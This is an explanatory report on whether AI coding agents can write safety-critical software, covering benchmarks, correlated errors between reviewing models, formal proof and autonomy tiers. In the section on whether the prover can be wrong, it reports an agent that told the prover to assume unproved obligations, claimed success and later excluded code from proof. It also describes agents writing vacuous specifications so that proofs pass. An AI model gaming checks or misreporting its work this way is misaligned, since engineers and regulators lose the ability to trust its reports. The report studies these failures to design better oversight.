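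Some headline figures rest on even less evidence. *RealEmbedBench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average pass rate of 16.67% for moving code from HarmonyOS to RT-Thread, another operating system for small devices. This figure comes from six models attempting one task, so it apparently means that one model passed. The paper scores most of its 5,142 samples by how closely the generated code matches the original text, which does not show whether the code works.

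The evidence on timing and memory is still weak. EmbedGym can catch a program that responds too late to a particular input. Flight software needs a stronger result, because under DO-178C reviewers should consider the longest time the code could take and the most stack memory it could use. A program can pass every timed test and still miss a deadline on some rare path through the code. The patterns these studies found in generated code, such as extra checks and occasional endless loops, are a reason to do this worst-case analysis with particular care.

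### What would a fair comparison with people look like?

Engineers make mistakes too, so an agent's fault rate is hard to judge without a human rate for comparison. The nearest figure for aircraft software is Rushby's rough estimate of a 1 in 10,000 chance that a Level A program still contains a fault. That estimate is for finished software, after years of reviews and tests, so comparing it with an agent's first draft would unfairly favor the engineers. AUMOVIO's functions had also gone through the company's normal process before they shipped, while the models' versions were raw output.

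The comparison can be unfair to engineers as well, because researchers usually give the model a clear and complete specification. Öztop, for example, stated the exact polynomial and starting value for CRC16. Real requirements are messier, and the Scania researchers had to consult the existing code to work out what the steering module's requirements meant, because these were of poor quality and relied on unwritten company conventions. An agent writing a new module would not have that code.

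Flight software has failed mainly because of bad requirements, not coding errors. An AI agent that makes fewer coding errors than an engineer but misreads more requirements would do better in every study that counts rule violations, yet its code could still be more dangerous.

A fair experiment would give the same imperfect requirements to agents and to experienced engineers, put both sets of code through the same reviews and tests, and count the faults that each check caught. The most important measure would be escaped defects, the faults that got past every check. They should be rare, so the experiment would have to be much larger than any of these studies, or follow the software into service.

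### Reported use in industry

Zinovyeva and colleagues describe a two-week pilot in which nine AUMOVIO developers used an AI assistant for their own work on production C and C++. Most of the authors were at Amazon Web Services, which sells the cloud services that run the assistant, so this is partly a vendor's account. One example function in the paper carries an ASIL D label, but the paper describes the pilot only as work on active projects and does not break it down by integrity level.

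The developers rated their experience 3.9 out of 5 on average. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. One said the assistant's code always followed the company's rules, five said it usually did, two said it sometimes did and one said it never did. A tool that checks code against the rules was slightly more popular than the tools that write or edit it, and the developers also ran it on code they had written themselves. The researchers did not record whether anyone committed the generated code, so the pilot does not show that any of it reached a car.

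*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes a healthcare platform, now in production, whose main developer was a coding agent. The person who used the agent had no formal training in software engineering and could not have built the platform alone. This is not evidence that a regulator has accepted agent-written code for a Class C function, because a healthcare platform is not necessarily a medical device. AUMOVIO's pilot was more cautious and required qualified engineers to review everything the assistant produced.

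## Can one agent check another's work, and what must a person review?

Engineers can review everything in a pilot as small as AUMOVIO's, but a company whose agents write code all day will want other agents to review some of it. The standards require many checks to be independent of the author, and two agents may not be independent of each other.

### What the standards mean by independence

DO-178C applies independence to individual checks and accepts a suitable tool in place of a second person. A reviewing agent could therefore count as independent in principle, if the company could qualify it. *DAL A*, an encyclopedia entry on the older DO-178B, adds that the project must document the separation between author and verifier. EUROCAE explains that, at the two strictest tool qualification levels, a tool's developers should not write the cases used to validate it. So an agent that wrote a code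 generator for flight controls should not also write its validation cases.

IEC 61508 also requires an assessor to judge whether the project has achieved functional safety. The assessor must be further removed from the project at higher levels:

| SIL or systematic capability | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person or department |
| 3 | Independent department or organisation |
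| 4 | Independent organisation |

Yokogawa's *Functional Safety Assessments* states that where the table gives two options, the choice depends on the organisation and other factors. New technology and a lack of experience with similar designs favour the stricter option, so it would be hard to justify the weaker one for a project with agent-written code. Omron notes that an in-house group can count as an independent organisation if it has the right skills and its management and resources are separate from the developers'. Two agents that take instructions from the same team lead would not meet that test, even if different companies trained them. According to ABB, IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, is less rigid about independence.

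These rules guard against authors repeating their own misreadings, as they tend to do and as happened with "locked" in the landing gear warning, and against pressure to approve the work. LDRA says the factors that can affect a verifier's objectivity include workload and reporting structures. Running the reviewing agent under a separate department addresses the pressure, but it doesn't prevent both agents from making the same misreading.

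### Twenty-seven programs and a long argument

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of whether people working separately make different mistakes. Without discussing the work with each other, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a version of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it ran on a million more.

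The programs were good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. If they failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input is

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

With the measured failure rates, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026). The actual number was 1,255, and eight versions failed together on two inputs.

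Some of the shared faults were simple oversights. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle at one of them. More than one student tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and every shared fault that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities.

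Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped invent the technique of running several versions and comparing their outputs by vote, objected strongly, as did some of his former students. They blamed the result on a casual development process and inadequate testing. In their own study of six versions, only one identical pair was found among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and that their critics had not published a statistical test of how often that happened. They also cited a NASA study of 20 versions that confirmed their result and had one of the critics on its team.

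The reply gives only one side, and the argument went on for years. In 2005, Cai, Lyu and Vouk still called the matter debatable in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, and Lyu had been one of the critics. But Knight and Leveson have the stronger case on the narrow question of whether failures were independent, because they tested it. They argued that engineers should not calculate reliability as if the versions failed independently, but they never claimed that multiple versions were useless.

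### Do language models make the same mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a repeat of the experiment with agents. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in the million further tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, where 115 were predicted.

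Many of the failures came from one geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several vendors made this mistake in all three programming languages.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures per million, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the possible groups never failed. But the groups that did fail averaged about 415 failures each, and the worst had 419. Voting removed most of the mistakes that only one program made, but it did not remove a mistake that many of them shared.

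*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured the same effect on 224 contest problems with twelve models, most of them now old. Voting among three programs gave 27% of the improvement that independent failures would have given when one model wrote all three, and 44% when at least two models wrote them. Asking a model for an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so telling the same model to act as a sceptical colleague may not add much independence either. Failures also coincided more on edge cases, such as inputs at the limits of the allowed range, which safety software has to handle correctly.

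Models' errors are also correlated on tasks other than coding. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

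It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more errors, even when the models came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways than weaker ones when writing programs to solve contest problems. That task is closer to software development, but neither study covers the models companies use now.

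Models can also favour their own work. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) summarises research in which models rated their own output above that of people or other models, and the bias was stronger the better they could recognise their own output. Shared errors can produce the same effect even when a model doesn't recognise its own work. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own company, because it accepts any wrong answer it would also have given. Likewise, a reviewing agent that takes "locked" to mean any lock will approve the faulty gear warning.

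### What a second checker is worth

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of errors. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they miss exactly the same errors, both miss 10%, and the second checker has added nothing. In general:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, if the first did)

The last factor is the one a company needs to measure, and it cannot work it out from each checker's score alone. Real cases probably lie between the extremes. Suppose a project has 1,000 errors. Fifty are misreadings that every agent shares, and the other 950 are slips, of which each agent independently misses 50. Each agent still misses 100 errors in total, but adding agents soon stops helping:

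| Number of checkers | Errors left if misses are independent | Errors left if agents share 50 misreadings | Errors left if misses are identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 53 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 | 50 | 100 |

It is better to choose a checker that catches errors the others miss than one with a higher overall score. In the middle column, the third agent finds two or three more errors. A person who caught half of the misreadings and none of the slips would score poorly by most measures, but would cut the 53 remaining errors to about 28.

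### Four ways to pair a checker with an agent

The second checker that is easiest to set up is the same model in a new session, without the conversation that produced the code. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this with 150 errors planted in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, the new session got 28.6% and the original session got 27.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. Song's earlier *Cross-Context Review* (2026) found that a new session had a clearer advantage over a second review in the original session. A project should use a new session because it takes little effort, but should not describe it as an independent check.

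Self-review can also introduce new errors. In *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 212 past changes to open-source software that had each introduced a defect. They asked agents to make the same changes, without mentioning the defects. Claude Opus 5 completed the task and avoided the defect in 24.5% of cases, or 35.9% when it reviewed its own work. But the review also broke working code, and the model's success rate on the original task fell from 77.8% to 68.4%. A project should rerun every test after any review that changes the code.

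A different model finds somewhat different errors. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material together found 42.7% of the 150 planted errors. Replacing one with a review by GPT-5.4 raised this to 56.7%. Both models missed the same 65 errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses had been independent. The mixed pair also did not clearly beat two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. The experiment is small, and Song could not check some of the records against the models' raw output.

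*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that the benefit of pairing two models depends on which one writes the code and which one reviews it. The study used 116 programming problems and reviewers that could not run the code. GPT-5.5 solved 71.6% of the problems alone and 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed and corrected its programs. Claude solved 91.4% alone, but only 82.8% after GPT-5.5 corrected its work. The best pair of different models was therefore no better than Claude alone. The reviewers also rewrote the programs, so nobody checked the final versions. In a safety project, the reviewer should report problems and leave the changes to the author.

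Pairing an agent with a conventional tool gives much better independence, but only for what the tool can detect. *DO-178C*, a guide to an AI toolkit called V-Model Extension, argues that the toolkit's scripts provide the independence that Levels A and B require, because they audit coverage by matching fixed text patterns rather than relying on the AI that wrote the documents. The scripts will not share the AI's misunderstandings, but they provide independence for only one clerical check, which is much less than the DO-178C standard requires at those levels. The guide accepts that the scripts may also need qualification.

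A person is the most useful partner for catching misreadings, because an engineer may know things that are not in the text, such as that landing gear also locks when it is up. But people and models also miss some of the same defects. The changes that Patel and colleagues collected had all passed human review, and half of the defects went unfixed for more than 88 days. The agents then repeated many of them. One change made a Python program read a sequence of values twice, although some sequences can be read only once. The fix took one line, but all eleven models missed the problem. These are all cases that people got wrong, so they do not show how often people miss defects. The subtitle of *PROBE* (2026) reports that agents "find different bugs than maintainers fix", which is more encouraging for combining people and agents. But maintainers do not fix every bug they know about, so this is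 weaker evidence than showing that people and agents notice different bugs.

Whoever checks an agent's code should do so after each step, because this prevents later errors as well as finding existing ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), agents worked through a series of requests on the same program. A single unverified mistake raised the failure rate on the next request by 18 percentage points on average, nearly tripling it. Part of the increase came from harder requests tending to follow mistakes, but most models still did markedly worse than when they started from the developers' own code. When the earlier code had been verified, agents built on their own work almost as well as on a person's.

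### When agents write faster than people read

Human code review was imperfect before agents existed. In 2009, Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk analysed records from a training course for software developers and found that reviewing 200 lines an hour or fewer was effective, but even at that rate reviewers found only somewhat more than half of the defects. A reviewer would have to read far faster than that to keep up with an agent that writes 10,000 lines in an afternoon.

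Automated advice can make people less careful. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Those with the aid did worse, missing events it did not point out and following its advice when reliable instruments contradicted it. An agent's review can be more persuasive than a warning light. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed instructions can make models criticise correct code more often, or defend wrong judgements with convincing explanations that do not reflect how they reached them.

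Some evidence suggests that people are overconfident in AI-written code too. In 2022, Neil Perry and colleagues at Stanford found that people who used an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. Today's agents write far better code than that assistant did, so reviewers should have fewer faults to find, but they also have more reason to stop checking.

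A company can reduce over-reliance on an agent's report by having engineers write down their own findings before they open it. It can also plant a few known faults in the code and check whether reviewers find them. If reviewers stop finding these faults, the reviews have become a formality.

Reading a sample can show that an agent is doing badly, but it does not solve the problem of volume, because a clean sample is weak evidence about the unread lines. Suppose the 10,000 lines contain ten faults, scattered at random, and an engineer reads 1,000 lines. The sample has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of containing at least one fault. If the engineer notices only half of the faults in the sample, the chance of finding at least one falls to 40%.

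It makes more sense for people to review the work where agents are likely to make the same mistakes. Engineers should compare the software requirements with what the system engineers meant, and look for decisions that the agent made but didn't mark as derived requirements. They should also check the expected results of important tests. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that tests written after faulty code catch far fewer faults. People should also review disagreements between agents, since at least one agent must be wrong.

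This reading might take an hour for the gear warning, but from Level C upwards the rest of the code also needs checking. If people cannot keep up and no qualified tool can replace them, the agent has to write less code.

### Who answers for the code?

The FAA holds companies responsible for their evidence however they produce it, and EASA addresses its software guidance to applicants, holders of design approvals and developers. Within a company, named people approve the plans, reviews and test results. The independent assessor is also a person, according to the ISA Working Group's *Competency Framework for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2013), which describes the job as forming a judgement independently of those who design, develop or operate the system. An agent can prepare material for the assessor, who must still make the judgement.

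Inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive need not accept a favourable assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe, even though the Executive contributed to the 61508 Association's guidance on assessing software (The 61508 Association, 2023).

Some would say a regulator only needs to make clear who is responsible. Chief engineers have always signed for code they did not write and mostly had not read. A company that would have to pay for a crash has good reason to check its agents properly, and it knows its own process better than a regulator does. A rule about responsibility also stays useful as agents improve, whereas a rule about how many lines a person must read could soon be out of date.

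The objection to having agents both write and review code is that the chief engineer's signature would no longer rest on other people's understanding of it. Previously, one person wrote each part and another reviewed it, and either could explain it or refuse to approve it. If the engineer read only the agents' summary, the signature would show who takes the blame but would be little evidence about the code itself. Blame also corrects mistakes slowly, because a shutdown system may run for years before an emergency reveals its fault. By then, the same agent may have written software for a hundred other plants.

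The objection is the stronger argument where the signature is meant to be evidence of safety. Responsibility gives a company a reason to look for errors, but it does not help engineers see a misreading that they and their agents share. The strength of a signature as evidence depends on the checking behind it, so the record should state what the signer read, which tools checked the rest, and which parts only agents have reviewed. An engineer who signs to confirm that they compared "locked" with "down and locked", and with how the gear works, provides better evidence than one who signs for 10,000 unread lines.

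## Can formal proof make the author irrelevant?

Reviewers can share an agent's misreading, and tests try only some inputs, so some engineers look to mathematical proof. If a computer has checked a proof that a program meets its specification for every possible input, then the program meets it, whether an expert, a novice or a coding agent wrote it. It doesn't matter who wrote the proof either, because the computer rejects any proof with a wrong step. A company could then let agents write any amount of code and have people read only the specifications.

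This argument holds for the step from specification to source code. It does not cover whether the specification is right, or whether the compiled program runs fast enough on its computer.

### A proof in five lines

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in prover. In Dafny, the landing gear warning looks like this:

```
method Warn(alt: int, locked: bool, idle: bool, flaps: bool) returns (w: bool)
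  ensures w == (alt < 800 && !locked && (idle || flaps))
{
  w := alt < 800 && !locked && (idle || flaps);
}
```

The `ensures` line is the *specification*, a precise statement of what must be true when the code finishes. From the specification and the code, Dafny generates a *proof obligation*, a logical statement that must be true for the code to be correct. Here, the code's answer must match the specification's for every altitude and every combination of the other inputs. A *proof checker* is a program that checks whether a proof establishes the obligation.

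Dafny would catch the bracket mistake that five tests with full MC/DC can miss, because the mistake makes the proof obligation false when the landing flaps are set and the gear is locked.

This proof is easy because the code and the specification are almost the same. Usually they look very different. A specification might require a list to end up in order, while the code that sorts it contains several loops. The author then has to add hints, such as a fact that stays true on every pass through a loop. A wrong hint can't get incorrect code accepted, because the prover checks the hints too.

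Lean and Isabelle work from explicit proofs, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. Dafny, Verus (a prover for Rust) and SPARK (a subset of Ada with its own prover) mostly pass their proof obligations to a solver, a large program that searches for a counterexample and reports when none can exist. Solvers save the author a lot of work, but they contain much more code that has to be trusted than a kernel does.

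### What DO-333 lets proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, explains how an aircraft project can use proof as evidence. It covers three families of method, according to Military Embedded Systems: deductive proof, as in the Dafny example; model checking, which explores every state a model of the software can reach; and abstract interpretation, which calculates a cautious estimate of all the values a program could produce. In *DO 333 case studies*, Cofer and Miller applied all three to a flight guidance system to illustrate the evidence each provides.

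Proof can replace some reviews. For example, an applicant can prove that source code complies with its low-level requirements, or that the requirements do not contradict each other. Proof requires both sides of a comparison to be in mathematical form, so an engineer still has to check the highest-level formal requirements against the English text they came from.

Proof can also replace some kinds of testing, as *Testing or Formal Verification* explains. AdaCore's *Compliance with DO-178C/ED-12C Guidance* describes a project in which SPARK contracts, the equivalent of Dafny's `ensures` line, serve as the low-level requirements, and proof reduces the testing. But a prover usually works on source code, while DO-178C's tests run the compiled program, so the applicant must show that the compiler preserved the proven properties or analyse the compiled program itself. FAS's *FTP1037 Formal Methods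 Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020) covers how to claim credit for compiled code.

If proof replaces the tests, there may be no test runs from which to measure structural coverage. DO-333 asks for four other things instead. The applicant must show that:

- the proof covers each requirement completely
- the requirements together define what the software does in every condition
- outputs do not depend on data in ways nobody intended
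- the program contains no code without a purpose.

For agent-written code, these checks could be more useful than a coverage figure. Even if the agent's own test for the line that silences repeated gear warnings had brought coverage to 100%, a dependency analysis would show that the warning depends on `warned_before`, which no requirement mentions. The analysis would not help if the agent had also added a requirement for the line.

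Some testing is always necessary, according to HCSS's *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), a set of conference slides on the draft supplement. The compiled program still has to run on the target computer, because a proof about source code cannot show that a sensor responds on time or uses the expected units.

DO-333 also requires the applicant to justify that the method is sound, meaning that it never reports a false property as proved. Any formal model must be conservative, so that a safety property proved for the model also holds for the real software. A prover that replaces a required check needs qualification under DO-330. None of these conditions depends on who wrote the proof.

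### FORGE: proofs about generated Java

Few companies write their products in Dafny. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built FORGE, which lets a language model write ordinary Java and then proves properties of models extracted from the code.

The model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes a controller from numbered requirements. It has to follow a restricted style, with the main logic in nested if-statements, so that conventional software can identify the controller's operating modes and the conditions for moving between them. That software turns the Java into three mathematical descriptions, each for a different verifier:

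- Dafny checks individual transitions, such as whether the condition for entering a mode really leads to that mode.
- FDR4, a model checker, looks for situations in which the controller gets stuck or loops internally forever.
- Isabelle proves that every mode has an operation available and that certain facts about the controller's state always hold.

When a check fails, FORGE traces the failure to the Java code and writes a correction prompt for the next attempt, so the developer never has to read the mathematics.

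| | SRanger, a ground robot | Last Response Engine, a safety controller for an underwater vehicle | Chemical Detector, a robot that finds gas leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 23 | 51 | 81 |
| Operating modes | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Lines of Java | 221 | 613 | 618 |
| Single-pass runs that passed every check | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Runs with full feedback that passed | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
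| Attempts needed with full feedback | 2 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Runs without verifier feedback that passed | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The last row comes from an experiment that tested whether the verifiers' feedback helped the model or whether it only needed more attempts. The model received compiler errors and other structural feedback, but not the verifiers' results. All 15 programs failed at least one verifier. Dafny alone caught the problem in six runs and Isabelle alone in two, so dropping either would have let faulty programs through.

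The contrast between 15 out of 15 and 0 out of 30 is less impressive than it looks. All ten single-pass programs for the Chemical Detector failed to compile, which any Java compiler would have revealed. All ten for SRanger used the name `clock`, which clashed with a reserved word in the formal tools, so they failed at least partly for a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. In another case, Isabelle rejected a final mode in which the controller had nothing left to do. This was harmless in the Java, but the model had to add an idle step for the proof to succeed.

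A more serious limit on the proofs is that FORGE generates the Dafny contracts from the Java, not from the requirements. If the model writes the wrong obstacle-avoidance distance, the contract will probably contain the same error, and the proof will succeed. FORGE checks that every requirement is linked to some code, but Wei and colleagues acknowledge that this does not catch incorrect code.

The proofs are also about the extracted models, so they count as evidence about the Java only if the extraction is faithful. Wei and colleagues test the extraction and keep trace records, but they have neither proved that it preserves the program's meaning nor qualified the software that does it. They recommend that an engineer review the evidence. An aircraft project would have to close this gap to satisfy DO-333's rule about conservative models.

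### What agents can now prove

Wei and colleagues chose Java partly because language models had done badly in languages designed for proof. They cite CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks, of which models had completed about one from start to finish. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) has since reported 59 completed under the same scoring rule. Many of the remaining failures came from faults in the benchmark, and the paper's best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time on tasks without such faults.

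Progress on VeriContest, a set of about 1,000 programming-contest problems in Rust, has been even faster. In May 2026, the best model used Verus to prove 13.95% of the given solutions correct at the first attempt. In October, *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu et al., 2026) reported that Claude Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems from these problems in Lean. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The agents could revise each proof after seeing Lean's errors, so the two scores are not directly comparable. But Opus 5.5 also used Verus to prove 49 of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, with up to ten attempts at each. It may have seen some of the published Verus proofs in training, whereas no Lean versions existed.

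In Dafny, the usual test is to restore hints that researchers have removed from a finished program. The best score rose from about 68% to 89% for a single model, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Breen, Letson and colleagues then reached 92.7% in *AxDafny* (2026). When their agent had to write the program as well as the proof, it succeeded on 56.4% of 250 contest problems and 28% of the hardest ones. They used models from the first half of 2026, so current models would probably do better.

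Larger proofs are still difficult, at least on a small budget. *SeVerus* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) gradually removed the lemmas, the intermediate results that support the main proof, from six Rust projects that people had already verified. With $5 per attempt, the best agent proved 52 of 60 sampled targets after all their lemmas were removed. It failed mostly on targets that originally had many lemmas. These targets account for most of the benchmark's difficulty levels, and the agent could reliably solve only 35% of all the levels.

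A larger budget might help, since AI has produced much bigger machine-checked proofs in mathematics. But mathematicians usually agree on what a conjecture means before anyone tries to prove it, while each new program needs a new specification.

The results in SPARK are closest to safety-critical practice. Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, had agents write cryptography and network software, and the prover proved 49,280 obligations, about 44,000 of them for agent-written code. For one algorithm, supervising the agent took about six hours, while a junior developer took six weeks to write and prove a similar version. However, for most of the modules, the proofs show only that the code is free of run-time errors, such as arithmetic overflow or reading past the end of an array. Philipp obtained proofs of correct results mainly for parts with simple mathematics.

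AdaCore, which sells SPARK tools, had a similar experience with a simulated Mars rover. It reports that an agent proved the absence of run-time errors by itself and wrote contracts for the rover's behaviour, but had mixed success proving them. In another trial, AdaCore found that an agent could translate part of a C++ system into SPARK, but that automatic proof went "not very far" after that.

AdaCore now offers GNAT Foundry, which combines AI code generation with SPARK proof. The company's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, advertises that the product "proves every line". A buyer should ask what it proves about each line, because a proof that a line cannot overflow is much weaker than a proof that it calculates the right dose.

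### Can the prover be wrong?

An agent may get a passing result without a real proof. Early in Philipp's project, an agent could not prove some obligations, so it told the prover to assume them and reported success. Philipp banned such assumptions, but the agent later excluded code from proof in many places. Some exclusions are legitimate, such as those for code that communicates with the network, so a person has to review every exclusion.

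Lean makes such shortcuts easier to detect. Serbanuta and colleagues accepted a proof only if the agent had left the theorem's statement unchanged, character for character, and Lean reported no assumptions beyond its three standard ones. A short program can check both conditions.

The solver can also be wrong. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, found defects in five solvers and three proof checkers. One of the solvers was z3, which Dafny and Verus rely on. It sometimes wrongly reported that no counterexample could exist. An ordinary program is unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, but an agent that keeps changing its code until the prover accepts it has many more chances to trigger one.

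Philipp's remedy is to make the solver write out its reasoning as a certificate, which a much smaller program, called a checker, can check. Agents wrote the checkers and proved them correct with Isabelle and Verus. The checkers successfully checked all 3,726 solver answers needed to verify 20 Rust packages. This greatly reduces how much a project has to trust the solver, but the project still has to trust the Isabelle kernel, the front end of Verus, the programs that read the input files, and the people who reviewed the specifications.

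A safety project also has to satisfy a regulator that its prover can be trusted. NASA Langley's *DO 330 case studies KT* notes that formal methods tools have rarely gone through qualification. NASA funded simulated qualifications between 2014 and 2016. That study covers two tools, and NASA Langley's *DO 330 case studies RC* covers the model checker Kind 2. Users also have to check that a prover's assumptions hold. SPARK's prover, for example, makes assumptions about how proved code interacts with ordinary Ada, and NVIDIA's *Traceability to GNATprove Assumptions* relies on peer review to confirm some of them.

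### Correct but too slow

A program can be provably correct and still be useless in a control system because it responds too late. Breen and colleagues ran their verified solutions to the easy and medium problems on the original contest's tests. Of the 127 programs, 38 passed, 83 were too slow and six used too much memory. None gave a wrong answer. Dafny's inefficient translation into Python explains part of this. The specifications also set no limits on time or memory, so agents were free to choose slow methods that were easier to prove correct. *P³* (2026) similarly notes that agents sometimes satisfy Lean specifications with programs whose running time grows exponentially.

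DO-178C covers this problem separately, under its objective for accurate and consistent source code. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards* notes that this objective includes stack use and worst-case execution time. Conventional tools can estimate both, but they need details of the processor and the compiled code. *ESBMC* lists timing analysis as an open challenge for its own prover.

The compiler can also translate correct source code wrongly, so a proof about the source may not hold for the compiled program. Philipp's SPARK programs depend on a compiler that, unlike CompCert, has no correctness proof. Even a proven compiler could not guarantee that a sensor or memory chip works as its data sheet describes.

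### A correct proof of the wrong thing

The Dafny version of the gear warning still has `locked` where the system engineers wrote "down and locked". Dafny will prove that the code meets its specification, but the aircraft can still land without a warning when its gear is locked in the up position.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes show how serious a mistake in the requirements can be. A flight control function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), relied on one sensor at a time and could push the nose down again after the pilots raised it. Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted activation. False sensor readings triggered MCAS on both flights, and 346 people died. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof that it met them could have succeeded without preventing either crash.

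If engineers had also specified that no single sensor failure may put the aircraft beyond the pilots' control, a prover might have found a counterexample in a model of the design. But someone had to think of that property first, and an engineer who did would probably have seen the problem without a prover.

Philipp found smaller examples of the same problem in agent-written cryptography. In a secure connection protocol, the agent swapped two values in the formula for deriving keys. The prover accepted the code because no specification covered the order of those values, and the fault appeared only when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with existing software. In an encryption algorithm, the agent used a setting that was correct only for the smallest version. Published test values exposed the mistake. A new pump controller has no published test values, and often no independent program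 to exchange data with, so its engineers would have to create equivalent checks themselves.

### When the agent also writes the specification

If an agent writes both the specification and the code, it can make the proof succeed by writing a weak specification. For example, it could replace the gear warning's specification with `ensures w ==> alt < 800`, which allows the warning to sound only below 800 feet. A program that never sounds the warning meets this specification.

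Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often something like this happens. They had Claude Opus 4.7 follow an existing method for writing Python programs through Dafny. On 164 short problems, Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no `ensures` line, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification. The result shows that a high "verified" score can mean almost nothing, but it does not show that the model is incapable of writing `ensures` lines, because the examples in the method's instructions also lacked them.

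Vempaty and colleagues also built their own system, which rejects programs whose `ensures` lines do not refer to the specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are a likely cause, but faults in translation or in the tests could also explain the failures.

People write bad specifications too. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of CLEVER's 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong, and the CLEVER team accepted all of their findings. So somebody has to test a specification even when a person wrote it.

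One way to do this is to check that the specification accepts examples of right behaviour and rejects examples of wrong behaviour. Vempaty and colleagues applied a set of checks that included this one to 1,316 programs that had already passed both proof and hidden tests, and only 41% passed. For the gear warning, an engineer could describe an aircraft at 400 feet with its wheels locked up, its throttle idle and no warning sounding. A correct specification must reject that case. Thinking of it requires knowing how landing gear works, but not knowing Dafny.

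## Can integrity levels set how much autonomy an agent gets?

When people cannot read everything an agent writes, a company has to choose what they will read. One proposal is to base that choice on the software's integrity level. An agent could then do very little without a person when working on flight controls, but almost anything when working on a maintenance screen.

Five tiers make the proposal concrete. To *merge* a change means to add it to the project's shared copy of the code.

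| Tier | What the agent may do | What people do | Aviation level under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggest | Propose code | Accept, edit or reject each suggestion | A |
| 2. Full review | Write whole changes | Read every line before the merge | B |
| 3. Sampled review | Write and merge changes | Read a share of them | C |
| 4. Automatic checks | Merge whatever passes the tests and analysers | Write the requirements and tests, and investigate failures | D |
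| 5. Control of the evidence | Also change requirements and tests | Set goals and try the finished product | E |

The step from Tier 4 to Tier 5 is the largest. At Tier 4, faulty code may still fail a test that somebody else wrote, but at Tier 5 the agent can change the test, or the requirement behind it, until both match the code.

The last column shows one possible pairing, and it applies only to aircraft. A maker of plant controls or infusion pumps would need its own pairing.

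### The case for using levels

The proposal is easy to adopt because companies can use the existing levels, which regulators or assessors already examine. An auditor could check the merge records to see whether an agent had ever merged Level B code that nobody had read.

The rule also assigns reviewers to the code where a missed fault would do the most harm. If an afternoon of agent output takes 67 hours to review, those hours are better spent on the flight controls than on the maintenance screen. The rule does not depend on anyone's opinion of how good current agents are.

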